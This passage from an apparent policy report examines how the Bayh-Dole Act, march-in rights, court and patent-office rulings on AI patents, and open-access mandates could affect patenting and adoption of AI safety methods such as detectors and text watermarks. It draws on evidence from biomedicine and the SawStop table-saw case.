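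Three universities are a small sample, though, and all three are large and do a lot of biomedical research. The Act may have mattered more at smaller universities that had never patented anything. Norway's 2003 reform, which moved ownership from professors to universities, gives cleaner evidence of how ownership affects researchers.

The growth might also have come from patenting weaker inventions. *Universities as a Source of Commercial Technology* (Henderson, Jaffe and Trajtenberg, 1998) tested this by comparing citations to university patents from 1965 to 1988 with citations to a random sample of all US patents. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so important patents tend to be cited more. University patents were at first clearly more cited than average, but the gap narrowed in the 1980s. This suggested that universities had begun patenting more of what they already produced,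 including a lot of marginal work.

Sampat, Mowery and Ziedonis repeated the analysis in 2003 with more years of citations and found no decline. The earlier study had covered too short a period, because citations to the newer university patents took longer to arrive. In separate work, Mowery, Sampat and Ziedonis found that universities new to patenting produced less-cited patents at first and then improved. The evidence therefore doesn't support the charge that the Act permanently lowered patent quality. It doesn't show that the Act raised quality either, since citations measure the importance of what universities patented, not whether they would have invented it anyway.

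### Who makes money from university patents

A few inventions bring in most of a university's licensing income. Mowery and his co-authors found that each university's top five inventions earned about two-thirds of gross licensing income at the University of California in 1995, about 85% at Stanford and more than 90% at Columbia. Income is also concentrated in a few universities. Walter Valdivia of the Brookings Institution calculated in *University Start-Ups* (2013) that eight universities, or 5% of those reporting, received half of all licensing income in 2012.

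Most technology transfer offices lose money as a result. Valdivia estimated that over twenty years an average of 87% of universities failed to cover the costs of their offices. NCSES also concluded in 2026 that most universities do not fully recover these costs. A university may still want an office for other reasons, such as helping researchers start companies, but an office that needs revenue has a reason to hold out for a rare big success.

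AI safety seems unlikely to supply many of those successes. The largest earners came mainly from biomedicine, where a patent can cover the molecule a company sells and the company must pay for years of trials before selling it. A safety method is usually one step in building or testing a model. Developers can often write an alternative, and the university may never find out that its method was used, because developers run it on their own servers. A method that also made training cheaper would be different, since many developers might pay for it.

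### How defenders reach trillions of dollars

Defenders of the Act often claim that it has added nearly $2 trillion to the US economy and supported 6.5 million jobs. Both numbers come from *Economic Contributions of University/Nonprofit Inventions in the United States* (Pressman, Planting and colleagues, 2022), a study prepared for a biotechnology trade association and AUTM, the professional body for technology transfer staff.

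The calculation starts with the royalties that universities report to AUTM each year. Universities don't report how much their licensees sold, so Pressman and colleagues estimated sales by dividing the royalties by an assumed royalty rate. If a university received $1 million, a 5% rate would imply $20 million of sales, and a 2% rate $50 million. They then assumed that a certain share of the licensees' goods was made in the US. Finally, they added the suppliers' output, using national accounts that track what each industry buys from others.

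The estimates for 1996 to 2020 ranged from $631 billion to $1.9 trillion of gross output, in 2012 dollars. The choice of royalty rate alone can change the estimate by a factor of 2.5. Gross output counts the same value more than once as goods pass from supplier to manufacturer. The contribution to GDP, which avoids this, is estimated at between $333 billion and $1 trillion. Advocates mostly quote the highest of these estimates.

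Pressman and colleagues counted jobs in person-years, so their figure of 6.5 million over 25 years means an average of about 260,000 jobs at any one time.

A bigger problem is that the model doesn't compare these results with what would have happened if the inventions had a different owner. It assumes that licensed products do not displace others, so if a university's drug replaces an older drug, all of its sales count as a gain. It also doesn't show whether companies would have developed the same inventions under open licences or government ownership. The figures measure the size of the licensed economy, and the Act could be responsible for a large or a small part of it.

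There are biases in the other direction too. AUTM's survey is voluntary, and only 60% of the universities invited answered it in 2024. Sales also drop out of the count once the licence no longer requires them to be reported, usually when the patent expires.

In September 2026 the Bayh-Dole Coalition extended the same analysis to 2025 and raised the total to as much as $3.3 trillion of output. That is $1.4 trillion more than the older figure, but Palmer reports that the coalition attributes only up to $577 billion to 2021–2025. Something else in the calculation must have changed, possibly the base year for prices.

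### The government's licence and march-in rights

When a university keeps title, the government gets a permanent, royalty-free licence, known as the government-use licence, to use the invention anywhere in the world or have others use it on its behalf. If the university in the earlier example patented its detection method, federal scientists could run it on any model they tested, and so could a contractor they hired. An AI company could not rely on the licence to check its own commercial products, though it might be able to argue that the licence covered a model it was supplying to the government.

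The government's licence under the Bayh–Dole Act covers only inventions, unlike the Alignment Project's licence. Neither licence gives its holder a copy of any code or data. Federal grant rules separately let agencies use copyrighted work from a grant for federal purposes.

March-in rights reach further, because they can open an invention to private companies. The agency that funded the work can require the owner or its exclusive licensee to license other applicants on reasonable terms, and can grant the licence itself if they refuse. It needs one of four grounds:

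- The owner has not taken, or is not expected to take, effective steps to put the invention into practical use within a reasonable time.
- Action is necessary to alleviate health or safety needs that the owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying.
- Action is necessary to meet requirements for public use set by federal regulations, which the owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying.
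- An exclusive licensee has not agreed to manufacture substantially in the US, or has broken its agreement to do so, without a waiver.

The agency must first notify the owner in writing and try to settle the matter informally. If that fails, it must issue a formal notice stating the facts and the field of use that the new licence would cover, according to Tarter Krinsky & Drogin's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* The owner can appeal to a federal court. On the first and third grounds, the agency's order must wait until the appeals end. The health-or-safety ground has no such wait, which could make it the fastest of the four.

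The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, has received several petitions and refused them all. One of the strongest came in 2010 from three patients with Fabry disease, an inherited disorder that damages the heart and kidneys. Genzyme held the exclusive licence to Fabrazyme, the only approved enzyme treatment in the US, and contamination at its factory had cut production to about 30% of what patients needed. The petitioners had lost 70% of their dose, and their symptoms had returned. They asked NIH to let other companies make the drug in return for a 5% royalty.

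NIH replied that a new manufacturer would need years of clinical studies and regulatory approval, so a licence would not relieve the shortage. Genzyme also expected to be back at full supply within months. NIH had earlier refused to require licences in cases about the prices of two other drugs, because the drugs were available to patients, whatever their price.

In December 2023 the Biden administration proposed guidance that would have let agencies consider an unreasonable price when deciding whether to march in. The administration never carried the plan through, according to Higher Ed Dive. Patient groups see march-in as a check on companies that sell publicly funded drugs at high prices. Universities and investors argue that nobody will pay to develop an invention if the government can later license it to competitors.

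### Could "health or safety needs" cover an AI safety method?

The statute does not limit the phrase to medicine. Suppose the university gives one frontier developer an exclusive licence to the detection method, and the developer uses it on its own models and refuses everyone else. NSF could argue that other developers' models were dangerous without the method, and that the licensee was leaving a safety need unmet. This reading is consistent with the wording of the statute, though no agency has tried it.

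NIH refused to march in on Fabrazyme mainly because another drug maker would have needed years of trials. That reason would mostly not apply to a published detection method, which a competent engineering team might implement in weeks. The licensee couldn't keep the basic method secret, because a patent has to describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it.

NSF would find it harder to prove the need. The Fabry patients were already getting sicker when they petitioned, whereas the harm in a case about an AI safety method would usually be predicted. The licensee could also point to other ways of testing a model, or offer to test rivals' models for a fee. NIH's reasoning on drug prices suggests that such an offer might count as access even if the fee were very high.

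A march-in licence would also cover only the patent. If the method worked well because the licensee had trained a detector on thousands of labelled examples, its rivals would have to collect and label their own. The Fabrazyme petitioners seem to have foreseen this problem, since they asked for the cell line and technical know-how along with the patent rights.

Rivals could petition NSF but could not force it to act. In *Ciba-Geigy v. Alza* (1992), a company facing a patent suit argued that the exclusive licensee had broken the Act's rule on US manufacturing. The court held that this was no defence unless the funding agency chose to march in. A developer sued over a safety patent would probably also fail if it argued that a safety need was unmet. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, would have no say in whether to march in unless its parent agency had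 funded the work.

The ground on public use attracts less attention but could suit AI safety better. If a federal regulation required developers to run a particular kind of test, and one company controlled the patent on it, an agency could point to the regulation instead of proving a danger from scratch. The Clean Air Act already does something similar for pollution by letting a court order a patent owner to license technology that others need to meet certain emission standards. But no federal regulation currently requires AI developers to run such a test, so agencies cannot yet use this ground for that purpose.

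The Act also allows an agency to withhold title from the university before the grant begins, in "exceptional circumstances", if doing so would better serve the Act's aims. Agencies rarely do this, and they have to justify it in writing. For a project likely to produce a method that every developer should use, withholding title would avoid a dispute over march-in rights.

### The Harvard case

On 8 August 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Harvard's president that the university had breached its obligations on federally funded patents, and he announced an immediate review, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, by the law firm MBHB, distinguishes his two threats. He said the department would begin granting other parties licences to Harvard's patents, which is march-in, and would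 take title to inventions that Harvard had failed to disclose or elect title to on time. The government can take title when a university misses these ordinary deadlines, even if none of the four grounds for march-in applies.

In a letter, Lutnick gave Harvard until 5 September to list every patent that came from federal funding, with dates, licensing terms and commercial status. Quarles' *March-In Rights Revisited* points out that universities already report such information through iEdison, the federal invention database. According to Tarter Krinsky & Drogin, Lutnick also skipped the informal stage that the rules require. He declared Harvard in breach in the same letter that requested the evidence needed to determine whether it was.

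The Commerce Department's position has another weakness. March-in rights belong to the agency that funded the invention, and most of Harvard's federal research money comes from the health department. Unless other agencies joined in, Commerce could presumably march in only on inventions it had funded.

A Harvard spokesperson told MLex that the action was retaliation for the university's defence of its rights, and that Harvard was committed to complying with the Act. Even supporters of more frequent march-in disliked the letter. Justin Mendoza, whose organisation campaigns for access to medicines, told Higher Ed Dive that it lacked specifics, and that march-in could apply if Harvard held a patent on an overpriced or scarce drug.

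The case appears to have stalled. Commerce has not announced any licence or transfer of title, and Thomas Woodson wrote in summer 2026 that no agency had ever used march-in rights. Harvard's wider dispute with the administration continued in a federal appeals court in early October 2026, but the two hearings were about research funding and international students, according to *3 Takeaways From the Harvard v. Trump Appeal Hearings* (Moody, 2026). The patent threat may have been mostly a way to pressure Harvard, but it showed other universities that march-in can serve purposes unrelated to whether the public can use an invention.

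### Proposals to take a share of the revenue

In September 2025 Lutnick also proposed that the government take half of what universities earn from federally funded patents. *Commerce Moves to Take Cut of Research Patents* (Zhang, 2025) reports that he wanted to begin with a few universities and then reach a "master deal". Lutnick suggested that the money would pay for Social Security and help close a $2 trillion deficit. Universities earn only a few billion dollars a year from licensing. If they earned $4 billion, the government's half would cover 0.1% of that deficit.

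In 1980 the Senate passed a version of the bill with a repayment rule, but the final law left it out. Chan and Tierney conclude that the government would need new legislation or would have to write revenue sharing into future grants. They think universities could also voluntarily give up part of their royalties in exchange for federal help in enforcing patents. That might appeal to a university with a valuable drug patent, but for AI safety, help with enforcement would mainly make it easier to stop developers from using a method.

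The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, has already moved in this direction. Soon after Lutnick's interview, it published a broad call for research proposals under which it may require award winners to pay royalties or share revenue with the department. The call does not set a rate, and it is unclear whether any award has included such a requirement. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the same term could appear in an AI safety award.

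The Association of American Universities (AAU) called Lutnick's idea a 50% "innovation tax". In a December 2025 briefing, AAU (2025) argued that it would discourage investors and weaken partnerships with industry, and that universities don't profit from licensing because the law makes them spend the proceeds on research, education and the costs of technology transfer. AAU also concedes that most university patents earn little, so the tax would cost most universities almost nothing directly and would fall on the few with very successful patents. Its evidence on government revenue is weak, because it cites a survey in which members of the Bayh-Dole Coalition agreed with the coalition's position. The think-tank analyst Stephen Ezell had a better argument, that the government collects about 20 times more in taxes from university research parks than half of all royalties would bring in. But that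 comparison doesn't measure how much of the tax revenue would disappear if the government took a share.

Woodson proposes a gentler version in *Is It Time to Say Bye-Bye to Bayh-Dole?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A start-up using a federally funded patent would pay nothing until it had recovered its costs, then perhaps 5–10% of net profits until it had repaid some multiple of the government's investment. A company with very high revenue, for example above $500 million a year, would pay around 20% of profits. All payments would stop when the original patents expired, and the money would go into a fund for science or to taxpayers.

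Suppose a safety start-up grew out of a $2 million grant and had to repay three times that amount, or $6 million. If it made $10 million a year in profit after recovering its costs, repayment would take 12 years at 5% of profit and six years at 10%. These terms seem mild enough to deter few founders. But an AI company can have very large revenues and no profit for years, and during that time it would pay nothing, however widely it used the result.

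Revenue sharing could make research results more or less open. A university that keeps only half of its licensing income has less reason to patent a method and may be more willing to release it. The agency that collects the other half, however, gains a reason to prefer paid licensing to free release. Because the university usually decides first, revenue sharing might slightly favor openness for a typical safety tool, which has little prospect of earning income. The agency's interest could matter more for a commercially valuable method, especially if its officials had to report how much money their grants brought in.

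None of the proposals had become general law by late 2026, and Lutnick's master deal had not appeared. In October 2026 Joseph Allen, who worked on the original bill as a Senate staff member and now runs the Bayh-Dole Coalition, was still answering people who want to manage federal research like a government venture fund. He called that a "profoundly bad idea" in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation* (Allen, 2026). Unless Congress acts, a university that invents a safety method with an ordinary federal grant can still choose whether to patent it, whom to license it to and whether to give it away.

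## What patents on safety methods would do to later research and adoption

A university that wants to patent a safety method has to persuade an examiner and, if anyone challenges the patent, a judge. US judges have been throwing out patents on new uses of known AI techniques, while the US patent office has become more willing to grant patents on improvements to the models themselves. Studies of biomedicine suggest that patents in that field slow later research only a little on average. They have done more to stop laboratories from offering tests, which is closer to the purpose of most safety methods.

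### How US courts treat AI patents

US law does not allow patents on abstract ideas. Since the Supreme Court decided *Alice v. CLS Bank* in 2014, judges have applied this exclusion in two steps. They first ask whether the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what it covers, amount to an abstract idea. If so, they look for an "inventive concept" that makes the claims more than the idea itself, and carrying out the idea on an ordinary computer doesn't count as one.

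The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, first decided how the patent eligibility test applies to new uses of machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* in April 2025. Recentive Analytics had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes a broadcaster shows in each area. According to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025), the judges held that neither applying established methods to a new kind of data nor doing a human task faster is enough for eligibility. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case that December.

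Suppose the computer scientist in the earlier example detected a model's hidden abilities by training a standard classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into groups) on recordings of the model's internal activity. Her patent would probably fail, because only the data is new. Much interpretability and monitoring research works this way.

A patent claim on a new learning algorithm might do better, but the judges left that question for a later case. The law professor Dennis Crouch (2025) reports in *“Do it on AI” claims are Abstract Ideas* that Recentive's lawyer told the judges his client had not claimed a new algorithm partly because they might have seen it as an attempt to patent mathematics.

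A university has already lost under the Recentive rule. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute held a patent on interpreting ordinary language by looking up similar past cases. It and its exclusive licensee, CF Dynamic Advances, sued Amazon over the Alexa assistant (Crouch 2026, *The Recentive Ratchet*). They argued that nobody had used this technique on language before. In *Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute v. Amazon.com* (2026), Judge Dyk wrote for the court that novelty is a separate requirement and that a known technique applied to a new field is still an abstract idea.

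The suit began in 2018 and the appeal ended in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Keeps Defense Win in AI Patent Case at Federal Circuit* (2026). Apple had paid $24.9 million in 2016 to settle an earlier suit over the same patent. A patent can therefore cost other companies a lot of money even if it is later found invalid.

In July 2026 the Federal Circuit also rejected two Dental Monitoring patents on using machine learning to analyse photographs of teeth. The company pointed out that one claim required training on more than 1,000 labelled images, but the judges regarded that as an ordinary part of machine learning, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Incident to the Very Nature of Machine Learning*. A safety researcher whose detector works well because she labelled thousands of examples would face the same objection. The labelling may still be the most valuable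 part of her work, and she could keep the examples secret.

Neither the Rensselaer nor the Dental Monitoring decision binds later panels of judges, and neither makes all AI patents invalid. Sterne Kessler points to *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016), in which the court upheld a patent on automatic lip movements for animated characters whose claims set out specific rules that worked differently from the animators' own judgement. A safety patent that described an unusual procedure in similar detail would have a reasonable chance. The Supreme Court doesn't seem eager to settle the matter. On 16 November 2026 it declined to hear two more challenges to the way the Federal Circuit treats computer inventions (Brachmann 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*).

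### What patent offices accept

The patent office was more generous in *Ex parte Desjardins*. Google DeepMind had applied to patent a way of training a model on one task after another without "catastrophic forgetting", in which learning a new task destroys the ability to do an old one. The method has an obvious use in safety, because further training often weakens the effects of a model's safety training.

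In September 2025 a review panel under the office's director, John Squires, threw out an objection that the method was an abstract idea. The panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics, but held that they improved how the model worked. The office then made the decision a precedent. Kim (2025) explained in a December memo to examiners, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, that an application must describe the improvement in enough detail for a skilled person to recognise it, and that the claims must include the steps that produce it. By February 2026 the office was treating AI inventions more favourably than it had in years, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Patent Eligibility Has Shifted With One Machine-Learning Case* (2026).

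Eligibility is only one requirement for a patent. The panel left in place a separate finding that DeepMind's method was obvious, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *New Eyes on AI*, so DeepMind won on eligibility but did not get the patent. The Federal Circuit also doesn't have to follow the patent office's guidance, so some patents that examiners now grant will probably fail in court years later, after someone has paid for the litigation.

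Congress could override the courts. The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, a Senate bill, would replace the exclusions that judges created with a short statutory list. The list excludes mathematical formulas only when they are not part of a claimed invention, so most AI methods would become eligible for patents. The bill had its first hearing before the full Judiciary Committee in July 2026. The committee's chairman said members had reached no consensus, according to A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026). The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

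British law changed in February 2026, when the UK Supreme Court decided *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The company had applied to patent a system in which a neural network recommends music or videos likely to produce a similar emotional response. The court held that a neural network is a computer program, which the law excludes from patents "as such". But it also held that the exclusion does not apply to a claim that involves any hardware, which a neural network always needs in practice.

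The difficulty now comes at a later stage. Under the British patent office's *Search and Examination of UK Patent Applications under the Patents Act 1977* (2026), examiners set aside each feature of a claim that does not help solve a technical problem. Only the remaining features can make the invention inventive. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the patent office without carrying out this step, so nobody yet knows how strict it will be. It could be very strict for a filter that separates harmful text from harmless text, because the European Patent Office, whose approach the British court adopted, does not regard sorting documents by their content as a technical purpose.

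The British guidance also counts a network's weights as part of the program's instructions. The guidance concerns patent law, but it might help a funder argue that a duty to release software, such as the one in the Systemic AI Safety Grants, extends to weights.

For some typical safety methods, these rules point roughly as follows.

| Method | US courts | US patent office | UK patent office |
|---|---|---|---|
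| A standard classifier applied to a model's internal activity | Probably ineligible | Doubtful | Eligible, but may not count as inventive |
| A new training step that protects safety behaviour during later training | Undecided | Probably eligible if the claim sets out the step | Eligible, with a fair chance on inventiveness |
| A watermark with a specific rule for choosing words | Fair chance, because the rule is specific | Probably eligible | Eligible, but marking text may not count as technical |
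| A list of test questions | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible on its own |

### Patents that companies already hold

J. John Lee of the Computer & Communications Industry Association testified at the Senate hearing that the US granted nearly 50,000 AI patents in 2023. Patent offices have no separate class for AI safety, so it is hard to tell how many cover safety methods. IBM, for example, has patents on ways to make models harder to fool with altered inputs. It also gives away the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, software for the same purpose that DARPA partly paid to develop. The toolbox's MIT licence doesn't mention patents, so users have at most an implied permission to use any IBM patents the toolbox relies on.

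Dropout is the closest thing to a precedent for patenting a widely used training method. Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto developed it to stop neural networks from memorising their training data. It switches off random parts of the network during training. Google obtained a US patent on it in 2016. Researchers and companies kept using it, and Google does not appear to have sued anyone for doing so.

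Watermarking may be the safety method where patents matter most. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that lets other people check whether a machine wrote it. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues at the University of Maryland) describes a method in which the model chooses a random set of "green" words before it writes each word, then slightly favours that set. If half of all words are green, 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones. A watermarked passage might contain 140, which would happen by chance in roughly one in 100 million passages.

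The team designed the watermark's detector to run on open-source software, without access to the model. Teachers, newspapers and rival companies all need to check for the watermark, so giving one firm an exclusive licence on detection would make it much less useful to everyone else. Google DeepMind also released its own text watermark, SynthID Text, as open-source code in 2024, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which includes permission to use the relevant patents.

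### How patents could pile up

Universities and companies have used patents on safety methods sparingly so far, but if such patents became more common, a developer might need many at once. Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg examined this problem for biomedicine in *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998). Heller had noticed that shops in post-communist Moscow stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks outside, because several agencies and groups could each block the use of a shop. Heller and Eisenberg called this an anticommons and argued that biomedical research was heading the same way.

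A company that needs a dozen patented gene fragments has to bargain with a dozen owners, any of whom can hold up the product. Some owners of research tools also demand a share of whatever the user later discovers. Heller and Eisenberg thought bargaining would often fail because it is expensive, because universities and companies want different things, and because owners tend to overvalue their own patents.

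An AI developer might filter its training data with one owner's patented method, train the model with another's, and use several more to monitor and watermark it. If ten owners each asked for 1% of revenue, the developer would pay 10%. A drug company can't leave out a drug's active molecule to avoid a royalty, but an AI product usually works without its safety monitor. A developer faced with high fees might therefore drop the safety step, and its customers might never notice.

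There is also a reasonable case that patents help later research. Edmund Kitch, a law professor, argued in 1977 that a broad early patent lets one owner coordinate later work, so that rivals don't duplicate each other's efforts. Patents also disclose methods that a company might otherwise have kept secret, since most patent offices publish applications after 18 months. The Bayh–Dole Act, in a passage that Contreras reprints, aims for commercial use "without unduly encumbering future research and discovery", so Congress evidently thought commercial use and later research were compatible.

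### What happened in biomedicine

Fiona Murray and Scott Stern looked for an anticommons in *Do Formal Intellectual Property Rights Hinder the Free Flow of Scientific Knowledge?* (2007). Biologists often describe the same discovery in both a paper and a patent application, and the patent is usually granted some years after the paper appears, so Murray and Stern could compare how often other scientists cited the paper before and after the grant. They took 340 articles from *Nature Biotechnology*, 169 of which had a matching patent, and used the rest to estimate how citations normally change as a paper ages. After the grant, citations fell 10–20% below the expected level. The effect is modest and may overstate the harm, since scientists can use a result without citing it.

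Heidi Williams found a larger effect in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013). Celera, a company racing a public project to read the human genome, controlled the data on about 1,700 genes that the public project hadn't yet covered, for up to two years. Academics could use the data but not pass it on, and companies had to pay. Williams found 20–30% less later research and product development on these genes than on others, and the gap persisted after the data became public.

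Celera, though, used contracts and control of a database rather than patents. When Bhaven Sampat and Williams studied gene patents in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (2019), they found no important effect. Because applicants might choose to patent the most promising genes, they compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, about 1,500 applications in all. They also used differences between examiners, some of whom approve far more applications than others, which makes approval partly a matter of luck. In both comparisons, patented genes attracted about as many later papers, clinical trials and diagnostic tests as unpatented ones. The results may differ from Celera's because a patent makes the gene sequence public, while Celera restricted the data itself.

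The history of genetically engineered mice also suggests that access matters more than the patent. Harvard patented the OncoMouse, a mouse prone to cancer, and licensed it exclusively to the chemical company DuPont. DuPont restricted how academics could pass on the mice and wanted a share of any commercial results. It set similar terms for Cre-lox, a tool for switching genes on and off in chosen tissues. In 1998 and 1999 NIH persuaded DuPont to let academics use both on much easier terms. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray et al., 2016) compared research that built on these mice with research on other kinds of engineered mice. Research on the newly opened mice increased, and much of the increase came from new researchers and new lines of work.

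In *View from the Bench* (2005), John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen surveyed 414 academic biomedical researchers. None had abandoned a project because of someone else's patent, and about 1% had been delayed by more than a month. One reason is that only 5% regularly checked whether a patent covered their work. Getting physical materials such as cell lines from others was a bigger problem, and about a fifth of the latest requests went unmet. The equivalents in AI would be model weights and labelled examples, which patents don't supply and researchers can't simply do without.

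Laboratories that sell tests had a very different experience. Mildred Cho and colleagues (2003) interviewed 132 directors of US genetic testing laboratories. Because of a patent or licence, a quarter had stopped offering a test and 53% had decided against developing one. Debra Leonard, a co-author, gave examples at the Senate hearing in 2026. In 2002 a licence for a leukaemia test would have cost her institution about $300 per test, while the public insurance programme Medicare paid $55.39 for the test. Athena Diagnostics enforced its exclusive rights over two other genes and became the only US provider of tests for them.

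Leonard has campaigned against gene patents for years, and laboratory directors may blame patents for decisions they made for other reasons. But the contrast with Walsh's survey makes sense, because a patent owner gains little from suing a professor and has a strong reason to pursue a laboratory that is taking its customers. Before the Supreme Court ruled against patents on isolated human genes in 2013, one provider sold the test for inherited breast cancer risk for about $4,000. After the ruling, the number of available tests rose to 284. Cheaper DNA sequencing probably accounts for part of that change.

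Supporters of stronger patents said at the same hearing that uncertainty had kept tests from reaching patients. Sue Peschin of the Alliance for Aging Research described a university's Alzheimer's imaging test whose commercial partner withdrew after the patent office rejected further applications. The same could happen to AI safety tools, but only to the minority that need years of expensive development.

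### How much carries over to AI

The study closest to AI is *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), by Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman, because it covers computing. They examined 1,357 Federal Circuit rulings that upheld or invalidated a patent. The court assigns judges to cases more or less at random, and some judges invalidate patents more often than others, so the researchers could separate the effect of the ruling from the quality of the patent. After the court invalidated a patent, later patents cited it about 50% more often. The increase was concentrated in computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, and they found no effect in drugs or chemicals. Most of the increase came from small firms building on large firms' patents.

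Patents that reach an appeals court are rare and unusually valuable, so 50% is too high for an ordinary safety patent. The rulings also date from 1983 to 2008, before *Alice* made weak software patents easier to defeat. Still, the result makes the gene studies less reassuring, because computing products combine many inventions from many owners, which is the situation that worried Heller and Eisenberg.

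AI changes quickly, which should limit the damage from patents. The US patent office takes more than two years on average to reach a decision, and by then many methods are out of date. By 2017, DeepMind researchers had published a technique closely matching the one in the Desjardins case, and the company was still arguing over the patent application in 2025. But patent owners gain most from blocking methods that stay in use. Rensselaer's patent was issued in 2007, and its owners used it against a product that Amazon launched in 2014.

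A patent owner also needs some evidence of infringement before it can sue, and outsiders can seldom tell from a finished model how its developer trained it. Watermarks and some content filters leave traces that outsiders can find, so patents on those would be easier to enforce.

Frontier developers publish reports describing how they tested their models and made them safer, and a patent owner could use these as evidence of infringement. If many safety methods were patented, a developer's lawyers would have a good reason to keep the reports vague. Developers that release their code and weights would be even more exposed to infringement claims, since anyone can inspect what they did. Many of them are universities and small companies that can't afford a long lawsuit.

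A frontier developer that receives a demand from a patent holder can often design around the patent. If the claim covers a detector trained on one layer of a network, its engineers can try combining several layers or measuring something else. This takes engineering time and may produce a slightly worse detector. UK law lets university researchers experiment on a patented invention to learn more about it, but American universities have had almost no such protection since *Madey v. Duke* (2002). Judging by Walsh's survey, most university researchers would probably be safe in practice because nobody would bother to sue them.

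### SawStop and the rule that never came

Designing around a patent becomes much harder when a regulator requires something that the patent covers. This happened with table saws in the US, which were sending around 30,000 people a year to emergency rooms. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer, invented a saw that passes a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity, so a touch changes the signal and triggers a brake. The blade stops within about five milliseconds, and the user typically gets a nick instead of losing a finger.

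Gass offered the technology to the large toolmakers. In 2002 Ryobi nearly agreed to pay 3% of the wholesale price, rising to 8% if most of the industry signed up. The manufacturers objected to the cost, and some seem to have worried that a safer saw would make their other saws look defective in court. In 2003 Gass and his partners petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, to require this kind of protection on all table saws. They also founded SawStop, which began selling its own saws in 2004.

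The toolmakers could now say that the man asking for the rule owned the patents they would need to comply with it. The commission tried to avoid favouring one product by proposing a performance standard in 2017, under which a blade could cut no deeper than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe moving towards it at one metre per second. In principle, a company could meet this standard in any way. But Bosch had already tried a different mechanism, which dropped the blade below the table, and SawStop had taken it to the US International Trade Commission. In January 2017 the trade commission found that Bosch's saw infringed two SawStop patents and barred its import.

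In February 2024, SawStop promised to give up an important patent, due to expire in 2033, once a rule took effect. Some of its original patents were already close to expiring. The safety commission never issued a final rule.

Patents were only one obstacle to the rule, since toolmakers would have fought its cost anyway and the commission was divided. The patents did help Gass build a company around a safer saw that established manufacturers had declined to make. But they also gave opponents of the rule a partly true argument, which the owner did not answer for 21 years.

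The same dispute could arise if a government required AI developers to watermark text or run a particular test. If federal money had paid for the patented method, the US government could at least try to use its march-in rights, which it did not have over SawStop's patents. A funder could instead make the grant conditional on a patent pledge, a public promise not to enforce a patent against certain uses. The university would give up little by agreeing then, because it would not yet have a licensee or royalties.

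## Rules that require open papers, data and code

A patent pledge keeps a method free to use, but it doesn't require anyone to release the paper, data or code. Funders get those released through openness mandates, which make release a condition of the grant. A workable mandate specifies what researchers must release, when and under which licence, and who checks that they did. Public funders have settled most of these details for papers, some for data and very few for code.

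### American rules on papers

NIH's experience shows how much open-access rules depend on checking compliance. In 2005 NIH asked researchers to put their papers in PubMed Central, its free online archive, and received fewer than 5% of them. Congress made this compulsory from 2008 but let papers stay behind a paywall for up to a year. NIH later began delaying payments on grants with missing papers.

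The current NIH policy removes the one-year wait and covers manuscripts that journals accept on or after 1 July 2025. According to the Becker Medical Library, authors must send the accepted version to PubMed Central immediately, and NIH releases it on the day the journal publishes it. An NIH notice applies the rule to work the agency funded only in part, and to contracts and other transactions as well as grants. The UNT Health Science Center warns its researchers that non-compliance could put their current and future funding at risk.

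Authors give NIH a licence to post the manuscript, so readers get a free copy but no general permission to republish or adapt it. A free copy is usually enough when the paper describes a method, since the ideas are free to use anyway. The restriction matters more if the appendix contains something that people want to copy, such as 500 test questions.

NIH can require researchers to deposit their papers because it holds a right called the federal purpose licence. Under the general rules for federal grants, a university may claim copyright in what it produces, but the agency keeps a free and irrevocable right to publish the work or use it for federal purposes. Authors Alliance's *Why Bayh-Dole has nothing to do with public access to articles* (2025) points out that the licence expressly lets agencies require deposit in a public repository. The licence covers any copyrightable work, so an agency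 could probably use it to require source code too.

Requiring free access to articles doesn't conflict with the Bayh–Dole Act or endanger university patents, though some critics argue that it does. The Act governs inventions that are or may be patentable, and an article isn't an invention even when it describes one. Publication in a subscription journal already counts as public disclosure, so free access doesn't put patents at further risk. Authors Alliance notes that a US court once counted even a dissertation on a German university's library shelves, listed in a card catalogue, as public disclosure.

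This answer works less well for NIH's latest plan. On 3 December 2026 NIH (2026) announced that it would propose a rule requiring all the researchers it supports to share results as preprints, complete drafts posted before peer review. Its director, Jay Bhattacharya, argued that many manuscripts appear late or never, according to Newsroom America's *NIH to Propose Draft Policy Requiring Preprint Sharing of Federally Funded Research* (2026). According to Marcum's *NIH Finally Gets Serious About Preprints* (2026), researchers would have to post when they submit to a journal, possibly many months before publication. A university that wanted a patent would have to apply that much sooner. A provisional US application is cheap, so the earlier deadline is more of a nuisance than an obstacle.

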